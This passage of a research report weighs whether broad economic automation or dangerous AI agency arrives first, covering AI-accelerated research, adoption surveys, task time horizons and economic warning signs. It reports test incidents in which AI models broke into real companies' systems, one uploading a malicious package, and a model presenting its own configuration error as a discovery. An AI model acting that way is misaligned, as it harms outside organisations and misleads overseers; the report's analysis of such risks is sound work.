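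An analysis by Epoch AI supports part of this. Progress on three of its four measures of ability sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools. Recent training had not concentrated on that kind of task, so some of the apparently general speed-up may be specific to the tasks that companies train on.

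Nostalgebraist's explanation also fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together. It doesn't account for the evidence that METR based its estimate of AI's share on but couldn't publish. On the public evidence alone, AI is clearly helping a good deal, but 80% is hard to defend.

The companies' own figures mostly describe how much they use AI:

- At OpenAI, agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every human working day by mid-August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.
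- At Anthropic, Claude led more than 26% of AI research work by August, up from under 1% in February. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes this figure from the company.
- OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

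AI usage can grow enormously without speeding up research much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. According to OpenAI's November figures, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and did well at checking training runs, but they failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs the models. If the steps of research are complements, those failures matter more than the successes.

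None of this is necessarily dangerous yet. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra believes Anthropic has since also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI helped much.

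### Why Patel changed sides

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for more than a year that AI's poor ability to learn on the job would hold it back. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

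The main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 AI could barely solve high-school competition problems, and by the autumn of 2026 it had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord had pointed out that there was still little sign of AI asking deep new questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept may be worth more to them than a hundred proofs. An AI company mostly wants a recipe that trains better models, and it can use one without knowing why it works, so persistence and wide reading, which current AI has in abundance, may be enough. One of Patel's examples is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told Patel that people could have invented it two years earlier.

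The argument depends on AI research being easy to check. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Cindy Wu objects that most of the work is choosing a good measure that a system can't game. Patel answers that pretraining loss is such a measure, and suggests others, such as how quickly an AI system masters a video game it has never seen. Loss is easy to check, but an AI researcher that aimed only to lower it could never have found the improvement from GPT-4o to o3, which didn't show in the loss. The other measures are more promising, though nobody has shown that improving a system's scores on them produces a better scientist or negotiator.

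Patel also looked into data, which many people expect to be a bottleneck. A study for the podcast compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. An automated researcher could do that work, so the finding is weaker evidence against the loop than it first seems.

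### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

Two weeks later, Patel brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together for the discussion mentioned in the last section. They disagreed less than Patel had expected, even though Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50% and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, put it at "10-20%".

Erdil told Patel that they differed mainly in how much they believed in the software-only loop. He said an explosion requires the gains to continue through many factors of ten, so that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. He doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a great deal. He expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do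 to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly once that happens.

A 20% chance of the explosion within about two years is a big departure from the 2025 article, which confidently expected waves of visible automation first. If the explosion happened that soon, most of the economy would have no time to reorganise before very capable AI existed. Erdil can still consistently think broad automation is more likely to come first, since his median date for full automation is 2040.

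The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle which position is right, because it mostly concerns the start of the loop. A doubling of the pace of progress is well within Erdil and Barnett's ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.7, ten times as much effective labour would make software research 2.4 times as fast, which is about what Cotra's calculation requires. To tell the two positions apart, we would need to see whether another tenfold increase in labour brings another large increase in speed or only raises it to 3.7 times the original, as the ceiling implies. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year, so we could find out soon.

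People also disagree about what the loop would produce. Patel thinks even narrow progress in AI research soon becomes general, because better learning methods tend to work everywhere. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at almost everything else. Several researchers who build AI systems are less sure. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes a cycle in which each new model amazes people, then starts to seem dumb after a month as they discover what it does badly. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra thinks it possible but unlikely that AI will become extremely good at whatever people can turn into a test while a gap persists between test results and real-world performance.

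If such a gap lasted, the loop would first produce AI systems that were superb at programming and mathematics but still handled people and unfamiliar situations badly. They could be very dangerous to computer systems, but a takeover that depended on politics or physical control would come later, and broad automation might come first. If the loop also closed the gap, a company could go from useful research assistants to dangerous general agents in about the time a large firm takes to choose a new software supplier.

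## Which has come first so far?

By December 2026, neither event had clearly happened. AI was not doing a large share of paid work across many industries, and nobody had shown that an AI system could take control from people if it tried. But about half of American employees had used AI at work, and models from three AI companies had broken into other organisations' computers. These partial forerunners show progress towards both events, but they can't settle which will come first.

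### How widely do firms and workers use AI?

The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. The share was just over 21% in the second quarter as a whole, according to TechInformed, and about 25% in figures reported in December 2026 by Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, it was above 60%.

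Older figures aren't comparable with these because the Census Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions", according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). A bakery that used a chatbot only for its accounts should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that, under the old wording, the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Under the new wording, it rose from about 18% to about 25% in roughly a year, or by around 40%. Adoption may therefore be growing more slowly than it was, but we can't be sure because the wording changed.

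Most firms are small, and large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms that use AI understates the share of workers whose employers use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper based on extra survey questions asked from November 2025 to January 2026, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees.

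Gallup surveys employees directly. Its August 2025 figures come from 23,068 employed adults (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*), and its February 2026 figures come from 23,717 (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). The latest figures are on Gallup's tracking page.

| Share of US employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 50% | 53% |
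| At least a few times a week | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |

Daily use grew by 60% over the year and occasional use by 18%, so most of the change came from people using AI more often. If daily use kept growing by 60% a year, half of all employees would use AI every day by early 2029.

Firms did not expect a sudden jump in AI use. In the Census figures to May 2026, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, which turned out to be slightly too low. Firms' earlier forecasts were too high. According to a government working paper described by TechInformed, businesses in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter over six months, but it grew by 14%.

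None of these surveys measures how much work AI does. A firm where one person drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as a firm where agents write most of the software. But the surveys do show that AI can't yet be doing a large share of paid tasks across the economy, because half of employees hardly use it.

### Where do the gains go?

People who use AI mostly think it helps them. In May 2026, 65% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI told Gallup that AI had improved their productivity, and 17% called the effect extremely positive. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive. But 37% said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, essentially the same share as a year earlier.

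The McKinsey survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and received 1,719 responses from 97 nations, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Many respondents work for very large organisations, so the results probably overstate how far a typical firm has got with AI agents. Even so, only 12% said their organisation was scaling up agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

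The flat 37% means that the profit gains from AI haven't reached many new companies, but they could still be growing in the companies that already had them. A company where AI raised profits by 1% last year and 5% this year would have answered yes both times.

Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that AI's benefits appear more in individual tasks than in wider workplace systems. The weak-link models would predict this. For example, an analyst who finishes a report by Tuesday instead of Thursday adds nothing to profit if the committee that reads it meets on Friday.

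The national effect would be small even without that problem. Suppose people who use AI daily save 10% of their working time, people who use it a few times a week save 3%, and everyone else saves nothing (these figures are invented). With the August 2026 shares, the savings would be about 2.1% of all working time. If every saved hour became useful output and the gain built up over three years, it would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. Economists would have trouble distinguishing that from the growth in ordinary good years.

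Jobs for young workers may change before total employment does. Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies, described earlier, found few layoffs but less hiring. A hypothetical firm of 1,000 people might normally replace all 150 who leave each year, 60 of them with people in their first job. If it hires 50 fewer beginners one year and as many experienced workers as before, its workforce shrinks by 5% without layoffs, but the number of beginners it hires falls from 60 to 10.

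This would barely change national employment figures at first, but it would be very obvious to anyone finishing university. Firms also hire fewer beginners when sales are weak or borrowing is expensive, so a poor job market for the young is evidence of automation only if it is worse in occupations AI can do than in similar ones it can't. Interviews with the 58 companies, all Anthropic customers, can't provide that comparison.

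### How long a task can AI finish?

The economic record so far could mean that AI still can't do most jobs, or that it can and firms are slow to use it. METR's best-known measurement, an AI agent's *time horizon*, is relevant to which is true. It is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The agent is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

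METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays software, machine-learning and security professionals to do more than a hundred tasks and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time humans took.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model on this test in January 2026. It gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In January, Cotra had predicted that the leading model would have a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

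METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. Daily use of AI at work grew 1.6-fold over a similar period. The units are different, but the contrast suggests that deployment lags considerably behind capability.

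The trend in these time horizons is more reliable than their absolute values. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. It also found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value behind a 40-hour estimate could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

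*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth in time horizons was therefore easier than it looked. That doesn't apply to the growth since 2025, which happened in the range where longer tasks really are harder for AI.

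### Why real work gives shorter horizons

METR's tasks are more clearly defined than most jobs, because they come with complete instructions and a program can score the result. METR also times people who are new to each task, more like freelancers than experienced staff.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such results with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's work. The comparison uses AI's horizon, meaning the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Extrapolating METR's measurements with a general index of ability gives a horizon of nearly 27 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times. Naam also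 finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks people give AI at work are impossible. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an AI system would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% were impossible, it could never reach 80%. Anthropic may also be well ahead of the other two companies, but it hasn't published comparable data. Impossible tasks probably don't explain all of a gap this large, though they make the 12-minute figure too pessimistic as a measure of what AI can do.

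The two kinds of evidence are easier to reconcile if AI's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, as Mertens and co-authors (2026) found for paid work. The table below shows why the rate of decline matters. In both columns, a hypothetical AI system completes half of all four-hour tasks.

| Time the task takes a person | Success if it falls steeply | Success if it falls gently |
|---|---|---|
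| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 24% |
| 160 hours | 2% | 14% |

(Success is 1 ÷ (1 + (t/4)ᵇ), where *t* is the time in hours and *b* is 1 in the steep column and 0.5 in the gentle one.)

OpenAI's figures look more like the gentle column. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (see the last section), while Naam calculates that they reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The match is rough because the two figures may describe different sets of tasks.

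A gentle slope affects the two events differently. Employers need reliability, and a system with a gentle slope fails even one-hour tasks a third of the time, so someone has to check all its work. For danger, the long tasks at the bottom of the table matter more, and there the gentle system is nearly six times as likely to complete a month-long project. In ten independent attempts, it would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 22% for the steep system. AI could therefore be too unreliable to replace an office worker and still have a real chance of carrying out a long attack.

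However, repeated attempts are rarely independent. METR found that on tasks about as long as GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again helps only with the mixed third.

### Work that needs judgement

METR's November update included some tasks that were not marked automatically. Models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In an evaluation based on observations from September, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than an earlier Claude model on tasks that are easy to check, but thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

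Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its employees' work by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). An employee's work would have to meet all of them to be acceptable, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the models' work on every task.

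The mistakes were often errors of judgement. While running an experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the result was hard to read. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that the newer models also fell short of the employee standard.

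Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample. But Epoch's work is almost all done on computers, where AI is strongest, so I expect most other jobs to be harder to automate, at least as whole jobs.

The remaining requirements may be the hardest, so these results also don't mean that AI is 65% of the way there. Progress can look sudden when AI's work on a task first meets the standard. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

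The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. According to a reader's comment under the Epoch essay, the best agent from the GPT-5 generation of models automated 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. These results are useful only as a starting point. Nearly half of the failures were below a professional standard, and more than a third were incomplete or malformed.

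Researchers disagree about which jobs to test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise tests such as OpenAI's GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from the O\*NET list of occupations. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks from the fields where they think the best models are most valuable, and leaves out industries such as government and real estate. They argue that a model like Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

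GDPval's approach is better for measuring broad automation because of its breadth. But the GDPx list includes cybersecurity, biology, chip design and AI research, which are also relevant to how dangerous AI could become. If customers in those fields are the ones who will pay for the strongest models, companies have a commercial reason to develop dangerous abilities before the ability to do an estate agent's job.

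In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, using a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick points out that this definition excludes most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

### The break-ins of 2026

The clearest evidence of dangerous agents comes from accidents. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people's programs could have downloaded it.

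In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. UK government testers reported a separate case.

Meta and Google had similar accidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) describes the Google cases. Three developers had these accidents within a few months, so a fault unique to one company's model can't fully explain them.

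These incidents show that AI can break into real organisations without a person directing each step, and that a model's mistaken belief can be enough to cause harm. A model willing to attack whenever it thinks it is in a simulation is unsafe if it can't reliably tell what is real.

The break-ins don't show dangerous general agency. People had given the models a hacking task, and the models continued it where they shouldn't have. By Carlsmith's criteria, the models had an advanced ability in one field that brings real power, and they could plan within a task. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the models were trying to gain lasting power over people, and an agent planning a takeover would have had good reason to hide. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, the break-ins probably belong near the "deviation" end, where people can contain the harm fairly easily.

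Hacking also resembles the work that AI does best, because an attempt to break into a system either works or fails. AI's success at hacking, like its results in mathematics, is therefore weak evidence of ability in politics or persuasion.

### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

The evidence from biology is less alarming, at least for older models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and co-authors, 2026; a different Hong from Epoch's) reports a randomised trial with 153 beginners in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

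A trial is much better evidence than a written test, because a chatbot can describe the right procedure and still be little help to someone with unsteady hands and a contaminated sample. Knowledge doesn't automatically become practical ability, which supports the economy-first view, in which the need for physical work and experience limits what AI can do.

But a trial can find "no significant difference" even when AI has a fairly large effect. Suppose 153 people were split about evenly into groups with and without AI, and AI doubled the chance of finishing the tasks from 10% to 20%. The trial would detect the difference only about 40% of the time.

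The trial's models are also well over a year old. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical risk, which covers known weapons. This precaution is weak evidence of what beginners could achieve in a laboratory, but it makes the 2025 result a poor guide to current models. The trial measured people using a tool, so it can't show how close a general agent is to being dangerous.

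### Two readings of the record

The three dates from the start of the report help to keep the evidence apart. In December 2026, the position was roughly this:

| | Broad economic automation | Dangerous general agency |
|---|---|---|
| Capability exists | For many checkable computer tasks, but few whole jobs | In hacking, but nobody has shown it across the range a takeover needs |
| In use | A quarter of US firms; 16% of US employees daily | Agents do long tasks, mostly with some human supervision |
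| Effects visible | Individual time savings, little change in how many firms profit | Break-ins during tests, no known attempt at takeover |

An economy-first forecaster can point out that AI was useful well before it was dangerous. Half of American employees used it at work in February 2026, months before Anthropic disclosed the first break-in, and the companies involved were already selling their models on a large scale. Christiano's original argument, that weaker systems come first and make money, implies this order.

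The break-ins also look like a smaller version of a disaster, a warning that Yudkowsky thought people might never get. The models did not hide what they had done, and the developers found out and told the public. An economy-first forecaster would add that people supplied the internet connection by mistake, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI's power depends on what people give it. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. If AI lacks judgement, that should hold back a takeover at least as much as it holds back the automation of office work.

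A danger-first forecaster would answer that occasional chatbot use is a very low bar for broad automation. On the stricter definition, which requires AI to do a large share of paid tasks, that is still some way off, but AI has already attacked real companies. Those break-ins happened during tests, which add almost nothing to GDP. Time horizons grew about tenfold in a year while the share of firms reporting a profit from AI didn't change, as one would expect from Kokotajlo's argument about different delays.

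Published data might also understate how far ahead the capabilities are. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and that they use something like 10,000 times more computing power on them than ordinary customers use. Surveys of firms can't capture these unreleased models, because no firm outside the AI industry can buy them.

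Each forecaster is right about a different comparison. Ordinary use of AI came before the break-ins, and the break-ins came before broad automation. The second comparison is closer to the question because it includes broad automation, but the break-ins are only a partial version of the danger.

That makes it fairly weak evidence. Suppose a danger-first forecaster would have given an 80% chance that AI would break into real companies before it did a tenth of all paid work. Suppose an economy-first forecaster would have given a 50% chance, since hacking is a computer skill and most paid work isn't. Someone who began evenly split between the two views should then move to about 62% for danger-first. The shift would be larger if economy-first forecasters had expected economic change to come before any serious harmful ability, but few of them claimed that.

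Evidence from a wider range of abilities would be more informative. The case that dangerous agents come first would be much stronger if AI learned to deceive experienced officials or run a long operation against active resistance while most firms still used it for drafting and coding. If AI took over whole office jobs before it could do either, and still needed people to catch errors like the one in Epoch's experiment, that would greatly strengthen the case that broad automation comes first.

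In software, the two have arrived close together. Computing firms are among the heaviest users of AI, and the skills that let a model fix one company's code also help it break into another's systems. Neither side's usual argument quite predicts this, but it would make sense if danger and economic value both come from the same ability, and if the field where AI learns fastest is also one where firms can adopt it quickly. In medicine and construction, the regulatory delays that Yudkowsky described could still separate the two by years.

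## Would economic signs give warning in time?

An *economic warning sign* is a change in output, productivity, jobs, revenue or asset prices that would show that dangerous AI is near while there is still time to act. GDP is the best-known candidate but the slowest to respond. Company revenue and share prices respond faster, but they reflect what customers and investors care about, which may have little to do with danger.

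### Output

The US government publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after each quarter ends, and revises it for years. Growth also varies for reasons unrelated to AI. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, economists using the usual statistical test would need nine years of data to be confident that AI had added one point to growth, but only one year if it had added three points.

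Part of the AI boom is also missing from the GDP figures. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) traces most of the gap to Nvidia, which designs AI chips in America but pays foreign firms to make them. For example, Nvidia might pay $10,000 for a chip and sell it for $40,000 to a foreign server maker, which sells it on to an American data centre for $50,000. Nvidia has created $30,000 of that value in America, but the accounts record no export because the chip was abroad when Nvidia sold it. They add the data centre's $50,000 of spending and subtract $50,000 of imports, so the chip adds nothing to GDP.

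Epoch AI estimates that this lowered measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points over a year, when the latest quarterly rate was 1.5%. If Nvidia keeps growing at its current pace, the gap could reach almost two points by the end of 2028. Taiwan's accounts leave out the same income, so it is missing from gross world product too. Another official measure, which adds up incomes instead of spending, does include Nvidia's profits, but it has larger errors, partly because people underreport their income to tax authorities.

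Correcting the error would make the figure for America's earnings from AI chips more accurate, but it wouldn't measure how much work AI does. It also wouldn't reveal a hidden boom so far. Goldman Sachs criticised the statistics on different grounds in 2025, estimating that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, most of it unrecorded (reported in Fortune, 2025). That is about half a per cent of American output, spread over nearly three years.

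A more basic problem is that real GDP growth averages the growth in each good, weighted by how much people spend on it. If goods that make up 2% of spending double in a year and everything else grows by 2%, total growth is only about 4%. Trammell told Epoch AI's podcast that new goods make up a small share of spending because few people can afford them, and very old ones because they are so cheap. The average mostly reflects the goods in between. Measured growth could therefore stay modest for a while even after full automation, although Trammell doubts that this would last indefinitely.

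Statisticians do fix some of these problems eventually, but a correction that takes more than a decade is no use as a warning. Computers seemed to add little to the productivity figures of the 1980s and 1990s, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* points out that a change of method in 2013 raised recorded output for the 1990s.

Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey want statistical agencies to start separate accounts for AI now. According to Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026), they put American AI output at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the economy, and estimate that it was growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. Most of that growth came from better algorithms. Such accounts would show a surge in AI much sooner than GDP does, but they would need careful reading, because a 27-fold increase in AI output doesn't make it 27 times as useful.

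### Productivity

Output per hour worked is a better measure of automation than total output, because it leaves out growth that comes from more people working. But a new technology can lower output per hour at first. Staff spend time learning the tool and reorganising their work, and statisticians count those hours but not the better procedures that result. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and later rise the *productivity J-curve*.

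Suppose a tenth of all firms start to rebuild their work around AI each year. Each firm's productivity is 10% below its starting level during the three years of rebuilding, and 20% above it afterwards. National productivity would be 1% below its starting level in the first year, 2% below in the second and 3% below in the third. It wouldn't pass its starting level until the fifth year, even though every firm that rebuilds ends up more productive.

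Individual workers may go through a similar dip. At the AI Engineer conference, an audience member recalled figures from Meta in which programmers lost time when they first used AI and saved time after three months, or possibly six. METR's Joel Becker found this plausible, but doubted that it fully explained why AI had slowed experienced programmers in a METR experiment. A half-remembered presentation is weak evidence, and better models could also explain a later gain. Still, the possibility of a dip makes a fall in productivity hard to interpret, because it could happen either when firms adopt AI in earnest or when AI doesn't work.

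### Jobs and wages

Employment figures come out every month, but unemployment may hardly change even if AI replaces many workers. If AI eliminates 1% of jobs each year and the people who lose them take three months to find other work, unemployment rises by only a quarter of a percentage point. Firms can also cut outside work before they cut staff, and a contractor who loses one of six clients still counts as employed. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a survey of 1,106 employed American adults in which one in five said AI now does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor.

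Capital's share of income may be more revealing, because if machines did nearly everything, their owners would receive nearly all of the income. The economist William Nordhaus proposed watching this share, and Trammell updated the analysis and found it about as flat as before. Trammell also calculated capital's share for individual goods. Of the $5 that a customer pays for a coffee, $1 might go to the café's staff, $1 to its owners and $3 to suppliers, who divide their part between staff, owners and suppliers of their own. By tracing the payments through each supplier, economists can estimate how much of the $5 goes to workers and how much to owners.

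In the semiconductor industry, about half of income goes to labor and half to capital, and this split has barely changed. If capital's share reached 100%, machines could go on making chips without any human workers. The share therefore indicates how much an AI system would depend on people, and could give earlier warning than GDP. However, the detailed American data come out only every five years, and high profits can raise capital's share without any automation. For example, part of the $30,000 Nvidia receives per chip goes to its owners, even if human engineers did all the design work.

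### AI companies' revenue

Revenue shows, often within weeks, what customers will pay for AI. Analysts usually quote it as a *run rate*, which is recent revenue extended over a full year. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. If it kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. This isn't a reasonable forecast, according to You and Bye, but they conclude that either the growth will slow within six years or AI will dramatically reshape the economy.

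AI revenue can grow because models improve or because more people use them. Growth from wider use fades once most potential customers have signed up, and it is little help in predicting what AI will be able to do next. Revenue is a fairly good guide to ability if each new ability opens a new market.

Falling prices can hide some of the growth in AI use from revenue figures. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, so revenue could stay flat from one year to the next while customers bought 13 times as much of the same AI. Revenue also leaves out the work that AI does for its own developers, since they don't pay themselves for it.

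### Slower sales, faster research

AI companies' revenue seemed to be accelerating early in 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that leading AI companies' revenue was growing eightfold a year, up from 4.7-fold in 2025. But Anthropic's quarterly growth then fell from about 144% to 47%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third. Meanwhile, METR found that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

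Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, thinks even the 47% figure makes recent growth look stronger than it was, because revenue seems to have barely grown between July and September. Quarterly totals can hide such a slowdown. In an invented example that matches the quarterly totals, monthly revenue is $3.0, $3.7 and $4.9 billion in the second quarter and $5.4, $5.7 and $5.9 billion in the third. Revenue then grows by 47% from one quarter to the next but by only 9% from July to September.

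Growth then picked up again. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, describes a "startling one-month surge" in the company's latest filing and a warning that growth may slow sharply. Growth of 47% a quarter is still 4.7-fold a year, as fast as the leading companies together grew in 2025. The previous quarter's rate would have been about 35-fold a year, which no company of that size could sustain. You and Bye had suggested in August that the boom might be temporary and that it happened because coding agents became good enough for serious use in late 2025.

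Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. New prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters, and without them growth would have been about 52%. Competition probably mattered more. *AI交易，增速开始不及预期* ("The AI trade: growth starts to fall short", 2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, mentions a strong new model from OpenAI in July, cheap Chinese models, and decisions by two large customers, Meta and Microsoft, to use more of their own tools. Anthropic may also have been short of chips, since it bought expensive computing power under short-term contracts.

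Sceptics such as Naam could explain the slow quarter differently. If AI is improving mainly on tidy, checkable tasks, customers with untidy work have less reason to pay more, and revenue is a better guide than METR's measurements to how useful AI has become. This could be partly right, but the ordinary causes are enough to explain one slow quarter, so that quarter is weak evidence against METR's measurements. A company can apparently double its pace of research without a matching rise in sales at the same time. Someone who relied on revenue would have become less worried that autumn, while METR's researchers were finding reasons to worry more.

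### Share prices, investment and interest rates

Investors can pay today for AI profits they expect in ten years. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic alone has committed about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

Share prices react within minutes, sometimes to news of little substance. On 8 October, Nvidia's shares fell 2.9% and Broadcom's 4.3% after news that OpenAI's revenue run rate was near $50 billion instead of the expected $70 billion. Huxiu reports that the gap came mainly from different ways of counting revenue.

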